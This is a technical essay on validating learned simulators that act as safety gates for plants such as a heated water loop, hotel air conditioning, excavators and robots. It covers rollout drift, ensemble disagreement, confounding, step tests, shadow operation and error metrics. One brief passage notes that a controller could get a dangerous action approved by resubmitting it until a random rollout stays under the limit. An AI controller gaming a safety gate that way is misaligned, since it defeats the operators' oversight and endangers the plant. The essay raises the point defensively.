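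The team also tested the models on simulated robots and on recordings from two real ones, a 27-gram quadrotor and a walking robot. The best type of model changed from one system to another, so a developer can't choose a model type based on someone else's results. On the quadrotor, networks trained on data with a lower control frequency predicted clearly better, even though each step covered more time. A water-loop simulator with five-minute steps would likewise need only 12 predictions to cover an hour, instead of 60 with one-minute steps, but it could miss a peak between two predictions.

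One early remedy was to keep rollouts short, as Janner and colleagues did in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which trains a controller inside a learned model. Lambert and colleagues object that short rollouts give up much of a learned model's potential for predicting the future. They add that most planning methods of the time looked 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little checking of how accuracy changed with the horizon. A gate that has to catch delayed violations needs longer rollouts, even though short ones can be enough for training.

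### Training on the simulator's own predictions

Later work has changed one part of this picture, which is how much the training method matters. Standard training minimises the one-step error from recorded states:

Σ (f̂(x(t), a(t)) − x(t+1))²

The simulator never receives its own slightly wrong output as input during training, but in a rollout it receives little else. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Multi-step training replaces the recorded state x(t) with the rollout's own prediction x̂(t) and still compares the result with the recording:

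Σ (f̂(x̂(t), a(t)) − x(t+1))²

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulator that predicts video of a robot arm from its planned movements. The base model, Ctrl-World, takes six recent frames and generates the next five for three cameras. The generated frames then become part of the input for the next clip, and within seconds a bowl on the table can turn into a blob.

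The training procedure starts from one recorded observation and has the model generate a random number of clips, from zero to nine, from its own output, so that training covers both mild and severe drift. The model then generates 16 alternative continuations of the resulting history, which is usually flawed. Each continuation is scored by its similarity to the recorded video. Late clips nearly always score worse than early ones, so the procedure compares each score with the average of the 16. An update then moves the model towards the continuations that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

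The test used 14 consecutive clips, about 11 seconds of video, from held-out recordings of a real arm. Retraining the model lowered a standard measure of perceptual difference by 14% on the two external cameras. It also raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.4 decibels on those cameras and by 1.6 on the wrist camera, or roughly 30% less squared pixel error. The retrained model beat the original on about 98% of the recordings, and human viewers preferred its video in 174 of 217 comparisons.

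Much of the benefit probably comes from training the model on its own mistakes rather than from the elaborate scoring. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version that simply regressed the recorded continuation from the model's own flawed history, as in the second formula, and it came within about 0.2 decibels of the full method on ten-clip rollouts. A developer of an ordinary process simulator could train it this way too. With either method, the retrained model still gets worse as the rollout gets longer.

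Several other video simulators train in a similar way, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on learned simulators that generate images or 3D scenes. The survey concludes that, where errors are unavoidable, being able to recover from them matters more than being able to avoid them.

In a simulator used as a gate, though, recovery can be a fault. Suppose a training rollout has drifted to 74°C when the recorded water was at 73°C, and a minute later the recording shows 73.1°C. If the drifted value enters training as a fixed input, the simulator learns that water at 74°C cools by almost a degree under this action, which real water would not do. When a later proposal does heat the loop to 74°C, the simulator may wrongly predict that the water will cool. Video models are less exposed to this problem because a drifted frame, such as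 one showing a half-dissolved bowl, is unlike anything in the recordings, while a drifted temperature is indistinguishable from a real one. A developer who uses multi-step training for a gate should keep one-step error, measured from true states, in the training objective and separately test the simulator on runs in which the plant did approach its limit.

### Lower prediction error, worse controller

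The usefulness of a rollout can also change with its length in ways that an error curve doesn't reveal. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, train robot controllers inside a learned video simulator and then test them in a conventional physics simulator, which plays the part of the plant. They compare three ways of training the video simulator:

- WMPO, an earlier method, minimises the squared pixel error of the next frame.
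- DRILL-VWI weights each frame's error by how often the controller visits that situation, how much better or worse than average the action turned out, and how confident the simulator is.
- DRILL-IMG adjusts the video simulator so that a controller trained in it scores higher in the physics simulator, using 30 runs there for every update.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, the controllers succeeded in the following percentage of attempts, depending on the length of the rollouts they had trained on:

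| Rollout length (steps) | WMPO | DRILL-VWI | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |

A longer rollout lets the controller learn from later consequences, but the later frames are less reliable. With WMPO, the lower reliability outweighs the benefit from the first horizon in the table onward, and the controller loses almost 18 points between 20 and 200 steps. With DRILL-IMG, longer rollouts help up to 100 steps. The longest useful horizon therefore depends on the simulator as well as the task, and a new training method can change it. The sweep covers one benchmark, and none of the experiments used real robots.

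DRILL-IMG's video simulator predicted less accurately than WMPO's by the usual measure, with 17% higher one-step squared pixel error. Its controllers still succeeded more often, by 13.1 percentage points across five benchmarks. Pixel error counts every part of the image equally, so a simulator can lower it by rendering the table more exactly while misplacing the gripper. Similarly, averaging a process simulator's error over 40 sensors can hide a bad prediction of the one temperature that has a limit.

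Prediction error still matters. A third method, RLVR-World, had the lowest pixel error and beat WMPO on every benchmark, and the best results came from applying DRILL-IMG to a simulator that RLVR-World had already improved. The 13.1-point gain disappeared when Kang and colleagues replaced the runs in the physics simulator with runs in the video simulator itself, so the video simulator could not be used to test itself.

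A simulator built to train controllers may also be a poor choice for a gate. DRILL-VWI gives a negative weight to actions that turned out worse than average, so its training may, by design, leave the outcomes of those actions poorly predicted. That can help when the simulator is only used to find which way to improve a controller, but a gate needs to be most accurate on those outcomes.

### Text worlds, and what a ratio can hide

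In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as simulators, predicting how a text-based environment responds to an agent's actions. Three of the environments follow fairly fixed rules: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). A fourth, WebShop, is an online shop with free-text search and a large range of products.

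The team let seven different agents attempt tasks in the real environment and then inside the learned simulator. Next they replayed the actions from the simulated attempts in the real environment. Their consistency ratio divides the success rate on replay by the agent's normal success rate. These are the averages for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Environment | One-step accuracy (%) | Success in real environment (%) | Success in simulator (%) | Success on replay (%) | Consistency ratio |
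|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

One-step accuracy is a poor guide to the ratio. TextWorld has the lowest accuracy, partly because the test demands an exact match and many wordings can describe the same state, but its rollouts remain reliable. A second simulator, based on Llama 3.1-8B, had nearly the same one-step accuracy as the first in each environment. This supports the older finding from robotics that the system being simulated matters more than the choice of network.

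The ratio needs careful reading if the simulator is to act as a gate. The agent based on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated TextWorld task, but only 69% of those action sequences worked on replay. A gate that approved plans on the strength of simulated success would have passed all of them, and 31% would have failed. The average of 0.92 hides this, because stronger agents did much better. In WebShop the error mostly went the other way. The simulated success rate was only slightly above the replay rate, but both were well below what the agents achieved in the real shop. For a gate, that would mean too many false rejections. (Failure here means an unfinished task, not damage, so these rates say little about how often a gate would miss a physical hazard.)

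Li and colleagues attribute much of the trouble in WebShop to its diverse search results. The simulator can't predict what the shop will return for a query, so it generates a list of products that may not exist, and the agent shops from that list. When they started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

Such a large recovery suggests that the main problem was missing information about what was in stock, more than the build-up of small errors. More training would not have supplied that information. The operator of a physical plant can run a similar check by giving the simulator one more real measurement at the start, such as the temperature of the heater's metal. If the error over the next hour falls sharply, a new sensor may help more than a better network.

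Reliability also depended on how the agent behaved. The main simulators, trained on GPT-4o's actions, were less reliable for weaker agents that acted differently. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the team replaced 4,000 GPT-4o runs with 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The more varied data raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was.

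### When several simulators disagree

A gate would be much safer if it could detect its own bad predictions. A common approach is to train several simulators on the same records, each from different random starting weights and often on a different random sample of those records. Fitting the data forces the simulators' predictions to agree where records are plentiful but not where they are sparse, so disagreement is a warning that the predictions may be wrong.

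For the water loop, five simulators would each run their own 60-minute rollout of the same proposal. If x̂ᵢ(t) is the prediction of simulator i and x̄(t) is the average of all five, their disagreement at minute t is

d(t) = √( ⅕ Σ (x̂ᵢ(t) − x̄(t))² )

The gate could reject a proposal if d(t) exceeds a threshold at any minute, or approve it only if all five rollouts stay below the temperature limit. The simulators must run separately for the whole hour, because feeding the average back to all of them after each minute would remove most of the accumulated disagreement.

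The weakness of the method follows from a simple identity. If x is the true temperature, then at any minute

average squared error of the five = (x̄ − x)² + d²

The ensemble can measure d but not the first term, the error that all five models have in common. Suppose the five predict peaks of 77.9, 77.9, 78.0, 78.1 and 78.1°C. Their disagreement is 0.09°C. If the true peak is 81°C, the average prediction is 3°C too low, and this error can't be detected from the five predictions.

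The simulators are likely to make the same errors because they were trained on the same records. If the pump draws in vapour only at temperatures outside those records, all five will probably extend the same smooth trend past the point where the plant's behaviour changes. A sensor that reads half a degree too low affects all of them equally, as does a missing variable. Networks of the same design also tend to extrapolate in similar ways, so retraining with different random weights may produce less variety than the operator hopes.

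The DRILL experiments tested ensemble confidence as one of the three weights in DRILL-VWI. Used alone, it raised average success on three benchmarks from 58.2% to 60.1%, about as much as success varied between training runs. The other two weights, each used alone, raised it to 64.2% and 66.8%. This result is weak evidence about gates because the weight only guided training, but it gives no reason to expect much from confidence alone.

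Engineers can test the warning before relying on it by training the five simulators only on records below 68°C, then checking whether disagreement rises on the records between 68 and 72°C, where they know the true outcome. If errors grow there but disagreement doesn't, the warning has failed on a mild version of the problem it is meant to catch. Even if it passes, engineers can use high disagreement to reject a proposal but need more than low disagreement to approve one. A model built from physical equations would provide a more independent check than a sixth network.

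### No common way to measure drift

These experiments report squared error, perceptual similarity, task success and replay success, over horizons counted in steps, clips or whole tasks, so their results don't show which simulator drifts least. Wang and colleagues find the same problem throughout their survey of 200 papers. Stability is a main contribution of 80 of the papers, and some claim stable rollouts of 40 seconds or of minutes, but they don't share a definition of "stable". They might measure it by pixel error, a statistical distance between sets of videos or the judgement of human viewers. Wang and colleagues found no analysis of the worst possible drift in any of the papers, and little comparable evidence on whether a simulator gives the same result twice.

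The survey also found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user query the state of a named object, or a physical quantity such as mass or friction, while the simulation runs. A gate has to compare such quantities with a limit. If the simulator produces only images, another model has to estimate the quantities from them, such as the distance between a robot arm and a person, and its error adds to the simulator's. The survey doesn't cover process simulators, which usually predict temperatures and pressures directly, so its findings may not apply to them.

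A measurement protocol for a gate would have to start with the quantity the gate checks. For the water loop, this is the highest temperature in the hour. The report should include how far the simulator underestimates that temperature, with the worst few percent of cases shown separately for proposals that come close to 80°C. The test should use the gate's own horizon, stated in both minutes and steps. The report should also list the real measurements the simulator received at the start and identify whether the actions came from old records or from the controller that the gate will supervise. A model that always predicts 70°C should take the same test, since a simulator that barely beats it has learned little about the effects of actions.

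If the simulator uses randomness, testers should repeat each rollout with different random seeds and count how often the verdict changes. Otherwise, a controller could get a dangerous action approved by resubmitting it until a rollout happens to stay below the limit.

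## Testing a simulator against real equipment

Before a simulator can decide what a boiler or an excavator does, engineers have to compare it with that boiler or excavator. They have six main methods, which run roughly from weak evidence to strong:

| Method | What it needs | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error on held-out records | Records not used in training | Accuracy one step ahead, under the old controller | Accumulated error; effects of new actions |
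| Full-horizon replay | Long unbroken records | Accumulated error for actions the old controller took | Effects of new actions |
| Step tests | Permission to move each actuator on purpose | What each actuator does by itself | Combinations of actuators; states too dangerous to test |
| Closed-loop comparison | Short runs of the new controller on the plant or a test rig | Whether controller and plant interact as simulated | Conditions that don't occur in short runs |
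| Shadow operation | Live measurements, but no power to act | What the controller would propose and the gate would decide | What those proposals would have caused |
| Supervised pilot | Permission to act, with an operator ready to take over | Real outcomes | Rare events; what would have happened without the operator |

Shadow operation is a good rehearsal because it runs the complete system in live conditions, often for months. But the plant never carries out the new controller's actions, so shadow operation is weaker evidence about the simulator than its place in the table suggests, and a single step test can reveal more.

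### Held-out records and replay

The records for a one-step test have to be properly separate from the training data. The water temperature at 10:32 is nearly the same as at 10:31, so if an engineer randomly assigns individual minutes to training and testing, a simulator can score well by reproducing values from neighbouring minutes in the training data. Holding out whole weeks, or preferably a whole season, avoids this.

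*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling hotel air conditioning. One part forecasts the temperature at each cooling unit five minutes ahead and learns from its error only after the new reading arrives, so every forecast is tested against a reading the system has not yet learned from. The team replayed 18 months of records from one hotel in this way. The average error was 0.38°C for the large air-handling units and 0.16°C for the small fan-coil units. However, temperatures in a building change little in five minutes, so a forecaster that repeated the latest reading might also do well.

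Full-horizon replay applies the rollout test from the laboratory studies to plant records. If testers feed in the recorded disturbances, such as the weather or the demand for heat, the simulator receives information that a gate would not have when it decides. Testers should use the forecasts that were available at the time, or at least report the results with both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a System-Level Surrogate for Hydraulic Excavators*, describe a long replay on real machinery. They trained a neural network to predict how fast an excavator's four joints turn in response to commands, and added up the predicted speeds to get the joint angles. The first stage used a conventional physics simulation with clean data and a 50-millisecond delay to imitate the hydraulics. The second used a commercial excavator moving freely, and the third used the same machine in a full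 cycle of digging, lifting, swinging and dumping. Each stage had its own training data, so they transferred mainly the method from simulation to reality.

During each test the network received only the recorded commands and its own earlier predictions. The root-mean-square errors in the joint angles, converted to degrees, were:

| Joint | Simulated machine (90 s) | Real machine, no load (383 s) | Real machine, digging cycle (295 s) |
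|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 2.2 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Boom | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Arm | 1.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Bucket | 3.4 | 6.9 | 19.5 |

Wang and colleagues call this a closed-loop test because the network's output is fed back as its input, but it is a replay because no controller reacted to the predictions. They conclude that the network can replace the machine for training and testing controllers. That may be true for early development, but an error of 8.4° moves the tip of a five-metre arm by more than 70 centimetres, which is far too much for a gate that has to keep the bucket away from a truck.

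They also report that the results mostly improved under load. The root-mean-square error of the predicted speeds fell for all four joints. But a gate that checks positions needs the predicted angles, and these fit less well under load. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. For the angles, it fell for all four joints, and for the arm it went from 0.97 to 0.73.

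The experiment also confirms the theoretical warning about small steady errors. With ordinary training, the predicted swing angle drifted during the digging cycle because the predicted speed was slightly biased. Adding a penalty on the average signed error over ten steps largely removed the drift. Predictions of the unloaded bucket's speed were poor (R² of 0.58), but their errors mostly cancelled, so the predicted angle stayed close to the real one (R² of 0.97).

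Vibration disturbed the angle sensors, so the team filtered the readings and used the filtered values for both training and testing. The filtered bucket angle typically differed from the raw reading by 6.3°, almost as much as the network's error without load. If the filter distorts the true motion, the network learns the same distortion and the test can't reveal it. An independent measurement, such as a camera survey of the bucket, would reveal it.

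### A heater that always runs when it is cold

Even a perfect replay can't show that a simulator predicts what an action causes. Suppose that the water loop heats a building. On cold days the building draws enough heat to cool the water by 1°C per minute, and the existing controller runs the heater at 10 kW, which warms it by 1°C per minute. On mild days the building draws no heat and the heater is off. The water stays at 70°C on both kinds of day. An engineer fits this model to the records:

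temperature change per minute = α × cold + β × power

Here "cold" is 1 on cold days and 0 on mild days, and power is in kilowatts. The mild days fit whatever α and β are, because both inputs are zero. The cold days require only that α + 10β = 0, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy that. Three of them are:

| Model | α | β | Predicted change at 10 kW on a mild day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real loop | −1 | 0.1 | +1°C per minute |
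| The heater does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The heater cools the water | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5°C per minute |

All three models match every record exactly, one step ahead and in a replay of any length. A new controller then proposes to preheat the loop at 10 kW on a mild morning. The real loop would pass 80°C after ten minutes, but a gate based on either of the two wrong models would approve the action.

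Statisticians call this confounding. The weather affects both the action and the outcome, so the records can't be used to separate the action's effect from the weather's. Another ten years of the same records would not help. Real records are noisier and contain exceptions, so fitting a model to them does produce a single answer, but that answer may depend on a few unusual days. Feedback creates a similar problem. If a controller opens a cooling valve whenever a room is hot, hot rooms and open valves occur together, and a model can wrongly learn to predict that opening the valve heats the room.

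Ali and colleagues trained the first generation of their valve controller in a simulator built from the building's own records. To predict the effect of a valve position, the simulator looked up the seven most similar past situations for that cooling unit and used the changes that followed. On some units, it reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves instead of the cooling effect. On most units, the simulated valve had no effect. In a check of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions in the simulator on 26, although they rose and fell together in the raw records. One controller made no progress in 600,000 training steps because the simulator wasn't responding to its actions. However, the forecaster in the same project was accurate to a fraction of a degree.

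A correction that forced energy use to rise with valve opening cut the error over six hours to about a sixth of its previous value. This kind of constraint is useful when engineers are certain of an effect's direction, but they still need data to determine its size.

The second generation dropped the simulator altogether, and Ali and colleagues give several reasons. The simulator's causal accuracy was fragile and varied from unit to unit. A controller trained in it from scratch reached situations with no records, and every remedy that worked brought the controller back to recorded situations, where a simulator isn't needed. The simulator also couldn't be used to judge the results that mattered, was slow to start, and was costly to set up for each building.

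The new controller learns every night from recorded actions and their outcomes, with a penalty for moving far from the installed controller's behaviour. Fixed rules limit how fast it can move a valve, and training can't change them. The paper describes the recorded outcomes as the one teacher that is "always correct about causality", which is a little too strong. The records are correct about what happened, but a learning method still has to estimate the effect of valve positions that nobody tried, and confounding can distort that estimate too. The penalty keeps this risk small by keeping the controller close to familiar actions.

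### Moving the actuators on purpose

One deliberate exception can distinguish the three water-loop models. If an engineer lowers the heater from 10 to 8 kW on a cold day, the water cools by 0.2°C per minute. Removing 2 kW changes the rate by 0.2°C per minute, so each kilowatt contributes 0.1°C per minute, as only the first model predicts. Five minutes of this cools the loop by 1°C.

In a step test, the engineer changes one actuator abruptly, holds everything else as steady as possible, and records how large the response is, how soon it begins and how long it lasts. The existing controller has to be off for that actuator, or it will counteract the change. The test should last long enough to include delayed effects, such as heat stored in the heater's metal, and the engineer should repeat it in both directions and at several temperatures. The simulator's prediction has to be recorded before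 the test, because once the results are in the training data they can no longer serve as an independent check.

Separate step tests of the heater and the pump don't reveal what happens when high power coincides with slow flow, so dangerous combinations need their own tests. Stepping the heater upwards at 79°C is too risky, so the simulator still has to extrapolate over the last few degrees, where a physical model or a test rig may be the only check.

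If the owner doesn't want to switch the existing controller off, engineers can change its target instead. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control*, did this for a system that generates electricity from industrial waste heat. The controller adjusts a pump to keep the vapour leaving the evaporator a chosen amount above its boiling point. While a conventional controller ran the pump, the team changed the target at random every 100 seconds and varied the flow of waste heat, partly so that the existing controller would not mask the system's dynamics. In the water loop, lowering the target from 70 to 68°C on a cold day would similarly change the heater power without a change in the weather.

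The team trained a neural network on 8,000 of the resulting records and tested it on another 2,000, with a mean squared error of 0.027. They then sent the same recorded pump commands to the network and the plant, and judged from the plotted curves that the network was accurate enough. But those commands came from the conventional controller, so the comparison did not test the network on the actions of the new controller they later trained. The "actual" plant also seems to have been a simulation rather than hardware. The paper gives the plant's physical equations in detail but describes no test rig, and one of its controllers learned from scratch on the plant over thousands of episodes, which would hardly be possible on real equipment. The study is still a useful example of how to collect data.

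How much the source of the data matters is clearer from Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025), in *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 100,000 records in each of several ways from four standard simulated tasks, trained a separate learned simulator on each set, and tested every simulator on all the sets. An expert agent pursued the goal of the task, a random agent chose actions by chance, and an exploring agent tried to reach as many different states as possible. The average one-step R² for three of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving two kinds of simulated robot, was:

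| Source of the training data | Pole on a cart | HalfCheetah robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agent | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Random agent | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Exploring agent | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| All three agents | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| States spread evenly over the whole range | 0.98 | Below −1 | Below −1 |

The expert's data were the worst for the pole because a good controller barely moves the cart. Records from a well-run boiler have the same weakness. Combining the expert's data with the random agent's added almost nothing, so the improvement came from the deliberate exploration. Spreading states evenly worked best for the pole, which has only four state variables, but failed for the robots because they have many more variables and most combinations of values never occur in normal movement.

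None of this involved real equipment, and Cestero and colleagues measured only one-step error. They warn that rollouts might turn into noise after a few steps. A plant owner can't let an agent explore every state it can reach, so small steps and target changes have to replace that exploration.

### Short probes and searches for failures

Engineers can also test whether a simulator reproduces the particular behaviour that its use depends on. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that generates training data for robots. A coding agent rebuilds a real scene in a conventional physics simulator from one short recording. It then runs brief probes of the skills that the task requires on several versions of the simulator, which differ in settings such as material and contact properties. Of the versions that pass every probe, it picks the one with the fewest changes.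 A certificate ties the results to the exact simulator files, so any later change to the simulator voids the approval. So far, the probes exist only for cloth.

These probes check that a task can succeed in simulation, since a robot can't learn to fold a towel if simulated cloth won't fold. A gate also needs probes that check whether it predicts failures. In the water loop, one probe might recreate the conditions of a past overheating incident and check that the simulator predicts the overheating. Without such a test, a simulator in which nothing ever overheats could pass.

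Probes are also limited by the recording, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can't be used to identify dynamics it doesn't exhibit. For example, a cup's weight can't be estimated from a recording of a robot that moves above the table but never lifts the cup. Their system labels each physical quantity as measured, fitted, assumed or unknown, and varies the uncertain ones across simulations. A gate could do the same and approve an action only if it stays within the limits for every plausible value of those quantities.

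Another of their checks would work well for validating simulators. Before relying on an automatic inspection of the generated videos, they corrupt a good video, for example by deleting an object or shifting an event in time, and require the inspection to detect every fault. Engineers could reverse the effect of a valve in a copy of their simulator and check whether the validation tests detect the change. Measuring one-step error on ordinary records might well miss it.

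A more active approach is to search for failures and use them to improve the model. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, did this in a detailed driving simulator to build a simple model of the errors in a self-driving car's vision system. A search program looked for situations in which the controller broke a safety rule. They added each failure, or counterexample, to the data for a revised error model, used that model to design a new controller, and repeated the process until the program found no more failures.

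In a test of emergency braking, the first controller relied on every distance estimate below 25 metres. The search found cases in which the obstacle was much further away than estimated, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. A later round of failures involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the warning cones. After 40 counterexamples, the final controller relied only on estimates below 16.5 metres. In a separate lane-keeping test, 11 failures were enough, and random sampling had found none of them.

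Targeted search therefore needs far less data than random testing, but it is harder to use for a gate because a boiler owner can't search the real boiler for ways to overheat it. Ghosh and colleagues could crash their simulated car as often as they liked. Engineers can instead search the learned simulator for proposals whose predicted peak temperature is just below 80°C, run milder versions of them on the plant, and refit the simulator to the results. This will find errors near the limit, but not a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

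The error model in the driving study assumes zero error by default wherever the search has found no failure. A gate should instead use a wider margin or reject the action in untested regions. Ghosh and colleagues note that failing to find a counterexample doesn't guarantee that the controller is safe.

### The new controller meets the plant

In a closed-loop comparison, testers run the new controller on the plant briefly and within a restricted range, then run it in the simulator from the same starting state and with the same disturbances. This tests the simulator on the actions that the gate will have to approve or block. Testers should compare the actions as well as the temperatures, because a good controller can compensate for the simulator's errors and keep the temperatures similar in both runs.

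For example, suppose the building cools the water by 0.8°C per minute. Each kilowatt of heater power adds 0.1°C per minute in the simulator but only 0.08°C in the real loop. The controller holds the water at 70°C in both, so the temperatures match, but it uses 8 kW in the simulator and 10 kW in the real loop, which reveals the error. If the heater's maximum is 9 kW, the real loop can't stay at 70°C, although the simulated loop can.

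Success on real equipment is also weaker evidence about a simulator than it looks, because a success rate by itself measures the simulator, the controller and the sensors together, and a robust controller can succeed despite a poor simulator. Robot controllers trained on data from Zhang and colleagues' system succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, while controllers trained on the same simulated movements but with ordinary simulator graphics succeeded in 26. The simulated physics was identical, so the difference came from the images.

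Engineers can use shadow operation to learn how often the new controller would leave the validation domain and whether the simulator's verdicts arrive in time. They can also check the simulator's predictions for the actions the old controller took. But if the old controller sets 5 kW when the new one proposes 9 kW, they don't learn what 9 kW would have done. The next proposal also starts from a state that the old controller produced, so the new controller's errors can't accumulate.

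Ali and colleagues have run their first-generation controller in shadow mode on 104 cooling units since September 2026. Its advice follows the room temperature in the right direction, but it swings between extremes on fan-coil units that read only the room temperature, a kind missing from its training. The trial also showed that the small units' fans were off 23% of the time, although the historical records showed them as always on. Replaying those records could not have revealed this. The team can't yet assess the effect on energy use because an energy meter is broken.

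Ali and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, and they are careful about what each can establish:

1. A comparison inside the simulator is a statement about the simulator.
2. Measures computed from held-out records, without a simulator, describe how the controller relates to the data, for example how far its actions depart from past ones.
3. Shadow operation tests the advice.
4. An active pilot tests real outcomes.
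5. A formal comparison of metered energy with an independent baseline certifies the savings.

The paper presents this scheme as a proposal, and neither generation of the controller has yet passed the third level. At the first level, the controller cut discomfort from 57.4% to 42.3% of the time while using 10% less energy than the simulated historical run. It was right to present these as results about the simulator only, given what the team later learned about the simulator.

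A supervised pilot finally lets the controller act, with an operator ready to take over. The planned hotel pilot would compare controllers on alternate days, so that both face similar weather, and would automatically return a unit to shadow operation if it performed badly. Ali and colleagues estimate that measuring a 10% energy saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months. Showing that a dangerous event is rare can take much longer.

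Interventions make a pilot test safer, but they also remove evidence. If the operator takes over at 78°C, nobody knows whether the water would have reached 80°C. Engineers should record such an episode as a possible false approval, not as a success for the gate, and check whether the simulator had predicted 78°C.

### How a model can pass and still miss a peak

At each of these stages someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. For the energy use of buildings, engineers commonly use two measures. If yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ the prediction, ȳ the average measured value and n the number of measurements, then

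CV(RMSE) = √( Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n ) / ȳ

NMBE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (n·ȳ)

CV(RMSE), the coefficient of variation of the root-mean-square error, gives the typical size of an error as a share of the average measured value. NMBE, the normalised mean bias error, keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a building averages 100 kWh a day and a model's daily predictions are alternately 10 kWh too high and 10 kWh too low, the model has a CV(RMSE) of 10% and an NMBE of zero.

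Ali and colleagues require an accuracy of at least 0.85, a CV(RMSE) of at most 15% and a bias of at most 5% in either direction. They apply these thresholds to the model that estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls, not to the simulator. On 43 days of validation data, the energy model met the first two thresholds, with an accuracy of 0.859 and a CV(RMSE) of 14.12%, but failed the third with a bias of 7.85%. The first two may be the same test, because both the accuracy figure and its threshold equal 1 minus the corresponding CV(RMSE) value. The team attributes the failure to a change in the building, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity in the air. They still describe the model as deployed. Over a separate 46-day period, the model's predicted total energy use was within 0.07% of the metered total.

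The limits of 15% and 5% match the monthly limits usually quoted from the 2014 edition of ASHRAE Guideline 14. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, wrote the guideline for measuring energy savings. The usual hourly limits are 30% and 10%. The hotel model meets the monthly limit for CV(RMSE) with daily data, which is harder than meeting it with monthly data because random errors cancel over a month. But even the hourly limits apply to energy totals and were never meant for a gate that has to catch a ten-minute peak.

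Suppose the water loop stays at 70°C for 50 minutes and at 84°C for 10 minutes. A model that always predicts 72°C has a root-mean-square error of 5.2°C. The average temperature is 72.3°C, so the model's CV(RMSE) is 7.2% and its bias is 0.5%. Both values are well within the limits, but the model underestimates the peak by 12°C and would approve the action.

Dividing by the average is part of the problem, because a large average makes any error look small. For temperatures, the result also depends on the scale. In kelvin, the same model has a CV(RMSE) of only 1.5%, because the average is 345. R², which is about zero here, doesn't have this fault because it compares the errors with the variation in the data.

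On one held-out period of the hotel data, an earlier version of the energy model had a CV(RMSE) of 8.56% and an R² of about zero. The CV(RMSE) was well within the 15% limit, but the model predicted the differences between days no better than a constant would. Its total was also 6% off, so it would have failed the bias limit. After retraining on 607 days, the model met both limits, with an R² of 0.40. That may be good enough to add up savings over months, but a gate on peak demand would need a limit on the error in the peak itself.

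### Credibility standards

Industries that have long relied on simulation have formal rules for judging its credibility, and these rules seldom use only a single error figure. Under NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, first issued in 2008, teams rate several factors separately, including validation, the quality of the input data and how robust the results are. A simulator with an excellent replay score can still rate poorly because its input data are doubtful.

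In 2018 the engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for medical devices. It requires more evidence for a model when the model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would be more serious. By this reasoning, a simulator that is the only check on a dangerous action needs the strongest evidence, while one that only ranks safe heating schedules could pass with much less.

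The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approving automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible for the conditions in which it uses them, which includes comparing them with physical tests. Every retraining of a learned simulator changes the model, so engineers should at least repeat the replays and compare the new version with the stored results of earlier step tests before a gate uses it.

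## Whether simulated verdicts match real outcomes: robot world models

Robot developers often have to choose between many versions of a controller (policies), and testing every version on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Several teams have therefore trained video models to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. Roboticists call these learned simulators world models. By running the same policies in the simulator and on a robot, a team can compare the simulator's verdicts with real outcomes. This comparison is more relevant to a gate than an error in degrees, but as in the text-world tests, failure usually means an unfinished task rather than harm.

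### Running the same policy twice

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) compared simulated verdicts with real outcomes on a two-armed robot. The team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict four camera views from the starting images and the planned arm positions. In each test, the policy receives real starting images and an instruction such as "put the brown bar into the lunch bag's top pocket". It chooses its next movements, the simulator predicts the resulting images, and the policy chooses again from those images. After eight seconds of this, a person watches the video and labels it a success or a failure. The team then ran the same policies on the real robot with matching scenes and instructions. It compared eight policies on five tasks, with 80 combinations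 of scene and instruction, and the whole study took more than 1,600 real trials.

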